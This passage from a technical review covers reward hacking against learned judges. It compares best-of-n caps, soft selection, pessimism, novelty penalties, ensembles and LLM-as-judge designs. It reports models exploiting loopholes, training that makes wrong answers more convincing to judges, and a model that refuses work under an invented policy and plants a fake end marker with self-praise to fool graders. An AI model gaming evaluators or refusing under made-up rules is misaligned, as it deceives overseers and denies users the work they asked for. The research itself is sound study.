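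#### Evolution and RL on the same rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared evolutionary search directly with RL. They built 72 simulated sets of rules with known loopholes: 32 came from real regulations that authorities had later repaired, 20 were synthetic, and 20 placed the synthetic rules in fictional worlds. A language model proposed plans, and a second, fixed language model simulated their outcomes and scored them. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. All four methods generated the same number of plans.

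| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| RL | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

RL did best on the historical rules, where 91 per cent of its plans matched a known loophole, compared with 79 per cent for evolutionary prompting. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights lets RL keep exploring when the other methods stay close to what the original model would write. The results on the other two sets don't support this as a general conclusion. Evolutionary prompting matched RL on the synthetic rules and beat it on the fictional ones, where best-of-n came first. Averaged over the three sets, RL and evolutionary prompting tied at 55 per cent.

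RL did have another advantage, in that its effects carried over to new rules. The best version of the model trained only on historical rules found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each of the other sets than models trained on those sets directly.

These results apply only partly to selection by a fixed judge. During RL, the researchers added a rule against each loophole the model exploited, so it had to keep looking for new ones. Repeated prompting received the same kind of feedback, but best-of-n did not. The loopholes were mostly in the rules, not in the language model that scored the plans. In a separate test, the model that wrote the plans could not reliably predict which of two plans would score higher. Generating the same number of plans can also take different amounts of computation.

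### People who copy what worked

People can run the same process without planning to. Suppose a learned judge ranks the posts in a feed, and people who want readers imitate what they see there. If the judge shows each post in one style twice as often as each other post, and everyone imitates a post chosen at random from the feed, that style's odds double every round. A style that starts at one post in 10,000 passes one half by round 14, as before. If only one person in ten imitates and the rest keep posting as they did, passing one half takes about 100 rounds.

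This process can happen without anyone knowing that the judge overrates the style or intending to deceive anyone. A creator may believe that a popular post is popular because it is good. A spammer contributes to the same process deliberately and probably speeds it up.

An exact copy of a good post would keep its quality. However, people rarely copy an entire post. They tend to copy what they can easily see and reproduce, such as its length, opening line or tone. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because imitators can match the length of a good explanation without supplying the explanation.

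The model leaves out several things that could slow imitation. Readers get tired of a style, and some creators care enough about quality to ignore what the feed rewards. Imitators also need to know which outputs succeeded. A creator can see that a post reached many people, but a spammer who cannot tell which messages reached an inbox has much less to copy.

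## Changing the selection rule: caps, softer choice, caution and several judges

Someone who cannot improve the generator or the judge can still change how they use the scores to select an output. They can draw fewer candidates, favor high scores less strongly, lower the scores of unusual candidates or combine several judges. Most of these rules have a setting that is hard to choose well without measuring true quality.

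### Capping the number of candidates

In the example with five outputs, a limit of eight draws would have prevented the decline under judge A and saved computation, but nobody could find that limit from the scores alone.

Gui and colleagues find it with an audit. A tester collects K responses to each prompt, marks each one right or wrong and sorts them by score. This single pool gives the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to K. If someone drew n of the K responses at random, the response ranked j from the bottom would win if it was drawn and the other n − 1 all ranked below it. The chance of that is

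C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 32 and n = 8, the top response wins 25 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent. Weighting the accuracy at each rank by these chances gives the accuracy of best-of-8 without any new draws.

Gui and colleagues split their prompts in half. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 with that of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, they capped n at whichever of eight sizes had worked best on that half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured the result on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

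Across the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier, the audit raised accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points on average, because most combinations didn't need a cap. In the six programming combinations where the top scores were unreliable, the average gain was 9.2 points. For four of those six, the best n was 1, so the cap meant ignoring the judge.

The audit needs many labels. These are easy to collect for programs, which a computer can test, but collecting them takes much more work when people have to mark every response. The tester also has to repeat the audit for each generator, since a judge's top scores can be reliable for one model's programs but not for another's.

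The scores alone are a poor substitute for labels. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the highest scores to predict where a cap would help. Their predictions scored 0.36, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. A few very high scores can belong to excellent outputs or overrated ones, and their spread is the same either way.

### Choosing softly

*Soft best-of-n* also draws n candidates, but it chooses among them at random, favouring high scores:

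P(candidate i) = e^(λ × score of i) / (sum of e^(λ × score) over all n candidates)

At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ fixed and a large pool, the rule approaches the exponential tilt that penalised RL targets, so drawing more candidates no longer concentrates the choice on the few highest scores. Under judge A with λ = 5.7 and 1,000 candidates, average true quality is about 0.67, compared with 0.10 for best-of-n.

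However, best-of-8 gives 0.68 with less than a hundredth of the draws. In this example, a soft choice limits the damage from setting n too high but does no better than a well-chosen cap. Gui and colleagues found much the same on real data. When they chose λ on half of the prompts, a soft rule based on ranks gained 9.2 points on the six unreliable combinations. The cap gained the same amount, but the soft rule used all 32 responses every time.

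Khalaf and colleagues choose λ with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs the scores and true quality of a sample of outputs, and it replaces each score with its quantile, u. Increasing λ slightly moves probability from lower-ranked outputs to higher-ranked ones, which changes the average true quality at the rate

d(average true quality)/dλ = Cov(true quality, u)

If the better outputs among those the rule currently returns tend to rank higher, the covariance is positive and a larger λ helps. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the covariance is zero, and a similar calculation finds the best n for ordinary best-of-n. The developer needs the true-quality labels only once, so they can come from a stronger judge that is too slow for everyday use.

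Zero covariance marks a turning point, which may not be the best setting. In the earlier example with plain, padded and excellent drafts, quality falls before it rises, so the turning point is the worst setting. If quality rises and falls several times, the algorithm may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Testing a range of values and comparing their true quality, as Gui and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

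Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft selection with trained judges. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. Each small model then chose from up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n improved and then declined, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak without the decline. The best λ was zero when a judge consistently disagreed with the larger model.

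A soft choice protects less when selection is repeated, because the tilts add up. In a very large pool, twelve rounds at λ = 0.5 have about the same effect as one round at λ = 6.

### Limiting how common an output can become

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue that best-of-n is limited because it has only one setting, n, for balancing the need for good candidates against the judge's errors.

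The judge's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between its score and true quality on ordinary draws. The selected output is compared with the output of a better generator. The *coverage*, C, is how many times more likely the better generator is than the original to produce a given output, averaged over the better generator's outputs. If the better generator draws evenly from the best tenth of the original's outputs, C is 10.

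With true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains no good output, and the second reflects the effect of the judge's errors, which grows with n. With the best possible n, the total is C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that this limit can be reached. If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.001, best-of-n guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.01, while the best possible method guarantees about 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly at every n, so a better proof could not close the gap.

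Their alternative, a *pessimistic* rule called InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of

w = max(0, (score − c)/β)

The weight is how many times more often the rule produces an output than the generator does. β is a setting, and the program chooses c so that the average weight over the generator's draws is 1. It then considers candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The weight increases linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in the tilt, and its maximum depends on β but not on the number of candidates.

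Under judge A with β = 0.075, c is about 0.45. Outputs 1 and 2 then have a weight of zero, and output 5, the worst exploit, becomes 7.3 times as common, rising from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. Average true quality is 0.76, compared with 0.68 for best-of-8. Best-of-8 returns output 5 about as often, but it also returns the mediocre output 2 16 per cent of the time. Once the program has set c, the pessimistic rule needs about seven draws on average, so it takes little computation here. But choosing this value of β requires knowing the true qualities.

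The measured benefits are smaller. Huang and colleagues compared the rule, at its best β, with best-of-8,192 on questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using four reward models. Of the 12 comparisons in which the language model Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers, the difference was clearest on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST. There, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 per cent. In the other 11, the reported margins of error overlapped, and best-of-8,192 had the higher average in four.

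The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule because the researchers chose the best β but not the best n. Their theory predicts only a small difference when answers are either right or wrong and n is well chosen. They expect a larger difference when quality has many levels, as when a grader marks a whole proof rather than just its final answer.

#### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-n's theoretical disadvantage depends on how one measures success. A few rare outputs with very high value can greatly affect average true quality but hardly affect the win rate. Measured by win rate, a well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee. They also prove that the pessimistic rule can fall much further short in win rate than a simpler alternative of their own.

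Their rule draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/M by score and picks one of those at random. No output can become more than about M times as common, however large n is. For a given M, the shortfall in win rate compared with a better generator is at most roughly

(probability that M-fold boosting cannot supply) + M × (judge's error rate on random pairs) + 1/n

The first term is the part of the better generator's output that the rule cannot reproduce even by making the original outputs M times as common. Only the last term contains n, and it shrinks as n grows, so extra candidates can only improve the guarantee.

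With M = 5 and a large pool, judge A's top fifth consists of outputs 3, 4 and 5, and average true quality is 0.79. With M = 25, only the two overrated outputs qualify, and the average falls to 0.36. A developer can therefore increase n safely but still needs to know something about true quality to choose M. Sriraman and Block did not test either rule experimentally, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when people can tune n.

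### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar outputs

A judge's errors may be more common on responses unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use this idea to adjust each score separately, with a method they call *caution*. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the activations in one layer of the reward model. It learns from ordinary responses by the generator, without any labels for correctness. Its predictions should be close for familiar kinds of response and further off for unfamiliar ones. The program then returns the candidate with the highest value of

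score − λ × ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖²

The method reverses a technique from RL that rewards a program for reaching situations it cannot yet predict, which encourages exploration.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the judge. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

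| Test | Judge's score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But using the penalty alone to pick the most familiar response beat using the judge's score alone on every test. On BigBench-Hard, adding the score to the penalty halved the accuracy at n = 512. The benefit therefore came partly from preferring typical responses, not only from correcting the judge.

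Some of the cautious rule's effect may have come from formatting, because responses in the expected format may have been the most familiar ones. In one case, the response the judge scored highest out of 1,000 was a long wrong answer that lacked the required final line, and the cautious rule moved it to 996th place. In another, the rule moved a short correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first.

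Larger predictors reproduced the activations about twice as accurately, but selection using them picked correct answers less often at large n. Yu and colleagues think the penalty became less useful because these predictors were also accurate on unfamiliar responses. The choice of activations mattered too. When the predictor was trained to reproduce a random network's activations instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent.

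#### Good but unusual outputs

The penalty depends on how unfamiliar a response is, not on whether the judge overrates it, so an original proof can receive the same penalty as nonsense.

In one series of tests, Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the total weight. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 71.2 per cent with the score alone and 81.0 per cent when the penalty had 80 per cent of the weight. With that weighting, a response whose penalty is one standard deviation larger needs a score four standard deviations higher to compensate, so an unusual response will rarely be selected, even if the judge correctly scores it highest.

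This may do little harm in school mathematics, where most correct solutions to a problem look alike. It could matter much more to someone generating a thousand research ideas or opening lines for a story, because they draw so many to find something unusual. The experiments don't measure this harm, since they record only whether the final answer is correct.

Checking whether an output is familiar also doesn't protect against a common exploit. Judge B's exploit makes up half of the generator's draws, so a predictor trained on those draws would learn to reproduce the activations it produces well. Rules that limit how common an output can become have the same weakness, because an exploit that is already this common needs only a small increase in frequency to be chosen most of the time.

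### Combining several judges

Another approach is to use several judges, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same outputs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

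Suppose a good answer scores 1 with all five judges, while a bad one scores 6 with one judge and 0 with the rest. Averaging the scores selects the bad answer, which has a mean of 1.2 against 1. Taking the lowest score selects the good answer, because the bad one's lowest score is 0. The variance penalty also selects the good answer, because with λ = 0.5 it reduces the bad one's combined score to −1.7. However, when the lowest score decides, a single judge can block a good output by underrating it.

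Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, but in some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They used best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. True quality never declined when they selected by the lowest score or with the variance penalty, but it did decline when they selected by the mean and the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the ensembles improved on the average single judge by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Under RL, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

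#### Why shared errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?*, according to the summary in Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). They found that ensembles work better when their members start from different pretrained models, but even then some kinds of bad response fool every member. Coste and colleagues' judges lacked this extra diversity, yet their ensembles still worked well. One possible reason is that reversing labels at random creates errors that differ between judges, although the ensembles also helped when the labels were clean.

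Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging can help. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This is the variance that J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges would have. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to just under 2, and adding more judges never raises the equivalent above 2.

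This limit also determines how many candidates an ensemble can choose among without overrating the selected output too much. If the mean error has variance v and the errors have light tails, the selected output's score among n candidates exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant error. Halving v therefore allows n to be squared without raising the bound. For example, an unlimited number of judges with ρ = 0.5 choosing among 10,000 candidates has the same bound as one judge choosing among 100.

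Disagreement between judges is a misleading measure of this risk. With five judges, raising the correlation ρ between their errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts the average disagreement by 90% but makes the variance of the mean error 4.6 times as large. The judges agree more because they make the same mistakes. A variance penalty cannot detect those shared mistakes, and it can also penalise differences that averaging would mostly remove.

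Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on judges' scores, however sophisticated, can reveal an error that all the judges share, unless someone makes further assumptions or has an outside measure of quality. For example, if every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better.

Random errors in the outside measure can look like errors the judges share. If a reference judge underrates an answer, all the other judges appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. The covariance between the judges' errors measured against one reference and their errors measured against the other then gives the judges' own shared error, because the references' random errors cancel out on average.

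### What each rule requires

A developer who uses a judge through an online service may see only its scores, and so can't use the cautious rule, which needs the judge's activations. The rule's predictor can learn without labels, but choosing λ and checking that typical responses are actually better both require measurements of true quality. An ensemble that takes the lowest score has no extra setting to tune, but detecting errors its judges share still requires an outside reference.

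| Rule | True-quality labels | Access to the judge | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Labelled pools for each task and generator | Scores | Less than before if the cap lowers n |
| Soft best-of-n | A sample for choosing λ | Scores | The full pool each time |
| Pessimistic rule | A sample for choosing β | Scores and their maximum | A pool for setting c, then draws until one is accepted |
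| Random choice from the top 1/M | A sample for choosing M | Ranking | The full pool each time |
| Caution | None for the predictor; a sample for choosing λ | Scores and internal activations | Training a predictor, then roughly doubling the cost of scoring |
| Five-judge ensemble | None for the lowest score; a sample for tuning a variance penalty | Scores from every judge | Training five judges and scoring each candidate five times |

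The cap is a sensible first choice for a developer who already has labelled pools. It takes little compute and did as well as the soft rule in the one direct comparison. Caution and ensembles can still be worth the extra compute when the best candidates are too rare for a small pool to contain one.

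## Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge outputs without any training on people's preferences. A developer writes a prompt that contains a question, a candidate answer and marking instructions, and the model returns a verdict. The developer can change the judge by rewriting the prompt. But the model reads the instructions and the candidate answer as one text, so wording in the answer can affect how the model marks it.

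The prompt can ask for a score, such as a number from 0 to 100, or for a choice between two candidates. It can also include a reference answer and ask whether the candidate agrees with it, which leaves the judge little to work out. A human check of one such judge on legal questions, reported in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), found that it had accepted about 3 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 15 per cent of the right ones. Judges can also follow what they learned in training when it conflicts with the reference, a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines.

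Without a reference, the judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, but it may respond instead to features that usually accompany right answers, such as fluent wording and orderly steps. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the prompt also included the passages, the same judge found the error.

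A better model does not make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a test of whether claims match their sources. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the sources scored 0.59 and the worst judge with them scored 0.78. Using an uninformed judge's comments to revise answers can also make them worse. In a test of following instructions, one model's answers at first met 84 per cent of the requirements. They met 70 per cent after the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87 per cent when the model was instead told to revise them without comments.

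### Choosing among answers to one question

A judge can agree fairly well with a reference overall and still be poor at best-of-n. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each answer already had a reference label for its quality. Landesberg measured how much of the possible benefit the judge's choices captured:

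recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21 per cent, and the judge picked the best answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice.

The overall correlation is misleading because it includes differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this has a higher correlation. This doesn't help best-of-n selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. In these data, differences between prompts made up 81 per cent of the variance in the reference labels. A judge that gave every answer the average quality for its prompt would therefore have a correlation of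 √0.81, or 0.9, with the reference, yet its choices would be random. To remove this effect, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels, which left a *within-prompt* correlation of 0.27.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67 per cent of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four get the same score, the program picks one at random, and the average quality of its pick is 0.74. Such ties waste most of the benefit of generating four answers, but they aren't reward hacking, because they don't favour any kind of output.

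Landesberg tested direct comparison on 7,000 pairs of answers and found that it produced far fewer ties than separate scoring. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, 60 per cent of the pairs tied and recovery was 21 per cent. When it compared the two answers in each pair, 4 per cent tied and recovery was 61 per cent. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made those pairs easy and inflated recovery.

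The evidence is mixed on whether comparing answers in pairs works better than scoring them when choosing among four. In a small test that covered all six pairs for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12 per cent with comparisons and 26 per cent with scores, and GPT-5's was 69 and 80 per cent. A larger but incomplete set of comparisons favoured pairs, with recovery of 51 per cent against 21 per cent for scores.

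The 21 per cent figure isn't typical of all judges either. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 69 per cent for GPT-5.2. Recovery also depends on the candidates. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

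The wording of the prompt also affects how well a judge detects real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges 102 pairs of identical answers and 102 pairs in which one answer was better. Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one identical answer to the other, but it did miss real differences. It chose the better answer in 82 per cent of the remaining pairs with a neutral prompt and in only 59 per cent with a stricter one, counting ties as failures.

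### More convincing but no more correct

Landesberg's judge mostly failed to find the best answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how training can make a model's wrong answers more likely to pass a judge. The language model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged its own answers without a reference. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and ran two rounds of this process, called self-play. Zhou also checked the model's answers to separate test problems against the official solutions. Neither the judge nor the training used this check, which Zhou calls a *hidden anchor*.

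On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

Because the model was judging itself, training might have made it a more lenient judge without changing its answers much. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark the new answers to 128 of the problems. It accepted 89 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 65 per cent before training. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

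The size of the gap depends on how often the generator is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning. In a test where the model could reason first, its accuracy was about 84 per cent and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The result is therefore most relevant to problems that a generator usually gets wrong. Even on those problems, training does not always produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. When Zhou repeated the experiment with the model Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose clearly in only three of five runs.

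#### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou then gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44 | 55 |

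In the run shown, the strict panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers after training and only 64 per cent of the right ones, so its approval did little to distinguish them. Over all three runs, it accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers on average. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, but shared errors explain only part of it. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that 47 per cent would still have passed if the three had made their mistakes independently.

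Training with a reward that required all three judges on the panel to accept an answer raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

### Committing to an answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before marking, with the candidate answer in view, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and counted a candidate as accepted only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, even though the candidate was still visible. This test used only 128 problems, so 1.2 per cent is about one accepted wrong answer. A version that hid the candidate had the same false-positive rate on all 1,319 problems and accepted 97 per cent of right answers.

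With this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems when given enough room to reason, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7 per cent if its answers didn't depend on the candidates. Zhou concludes from the 71.9 per cent that the candidate influenced the judge's solution. The judge may also have skipped the calculation despite the instruction. Either way, telling the judge to be independent was not enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that see an earlier score. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the score's influence in the case tested.

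Zhou also used the version with the hidden candidate as the reward in self-play. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

#### The same problem under best-of-n

Zhou found the same gap without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming tasks and judged its own programs. Tests hidden from the judge determined which programs worked. With one program per task, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16, the gap was 59 points.

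Part of this increase is automatic, since a larger pool of programs is more likely to contain one the judge accepts. But the extra programs raised the share of chosen programs that worked only from 27 to 29 per cent. This is reward hacking without overoptimisation, because true quality did not fall.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap at 16 programs to 38 points, and the gap fell further to 23 when that judge committed to its own solution first. When the small judge committed first, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

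### When the judge cannot solve the problem

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this weakness with repeated selection. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs for a task, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard prompt from a popular evaluation package. Gozel checked every program with further tests that did not affect the score.

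One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Nearly every program failed this way, so selecting a faulty program did not require finding a rare exploit.

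Having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the number of these failures to zero in both runs. On a second task, interpreting written durations, it increased them from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. One run ended with programs that passed exactly the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's solution, and the other ended with mostly correct programs.

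As a quick check, Gozel proposes having the judge solve the task a few times and testing its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time and, with the standard prompt, overrated only 4 of 96 programs. Neither model solved the duration task. The study covers four small tasks, and on two of them the generator wrote correct programs from the start.

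Gozel also examined the default prompts in nine evaluation packages from eight suppliers. None of the 24 prompts that could have asked the judge to commit first did so. Nine told the judge to work step by step with the candidate already in view, the approach that left the false-positive rate in Zhou's study at 71.9 per cent. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the prompts are public, so anyone can check them.

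### When there is no single answer

Having the judge commit to its own answer first also requires answers that a program can match. Two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that accepted only essays matching its own would reject almost everything. Judges can still write an answer first and use it as a guide. The prompt for the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), tells the judge to do this before comparing two responses. But the verdict is an overall impression, so a candidate can win without matching the judge's answer.

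Even a good reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that showing judges the original article made their criticisms of news summaries more precise. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of this improvement. A reference did help on questions with one right answer.

For tasks like these, developers have tried adding more judges, having the judge reason for longer, limiting its authority and correcting its known biases.

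### Panels of language models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for reward-model ensembles.

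The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and 67.5 per cent for the average one. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can therefore help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but measuring each judge's accuracy may be more useful than adding judges. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

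*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that the median of three language models' scores never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. The median also repeated 73 of 84 errors that a different type of judge had made with high confidence.

### Judges that reason at length

A judge can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the measure of true quality. They then used RL to train other language models against each judge.

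The judges that scored immediately led to ordinary overoptimisation. Their scores approached the maximum of 9, while the reference model's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor detailed marking criteria prevented it. With the reasoning judges, the reference model's scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

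But the answers had not improved. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, a trained Llama 3.1 8B refused and cited an invented policy against writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 or so outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference model's prompt to warn against the strategy, but this did not work.

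The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. This ranked the trained model above Gemini 2.5, although it was a small model and refused to answer.

Ordinary accuracy tests had not predicted any of this. The reasoning judge behind these refusals agreed slightly less with the reference model than the largest judge without reasoning did. The result also exposes a weakness in experiments that use a stronger judge to measure true quality, as Gao and colleagues did, because these refusals would have counted as a large improvement on scores alone. Best-of-n would probably not have found them, since an untrained model would almost never produce the whole pattern by chance.

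### Limiting what a judge can overrule

A developer who can't make a judge reliable can limit when its choice is used. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a method that starts with the most common answer among several candidates. For questions about retrieved documents, the judge's choice replaces the common answer only if the judge's choice appears word for word in the documents and the common answer does not. If neither appears, the program can use a newly generated answer that does.

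They fixed this rule in advance and tested it on 30 questions. The judge alone was right on 3, the most common answer on 6, and the restricted rule on 8. The rule never replaced a correct common answer with a wrong one. On a set of 300 questions, the rule was right 17.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 for the judge alone and 15.3 for the most common answer.

These differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. The rule also had an advantage unrelated to the judge, because it could add a new answer to the pool. In a separate arithmetic test, it used a newly worked and checked answer when one was available, so the judge's preference played no part. The idea still makes sense where documents can settle a question, although documents can contain wrong answers and may not contain the exact wording of a correct one.

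### Length, style and constant answers

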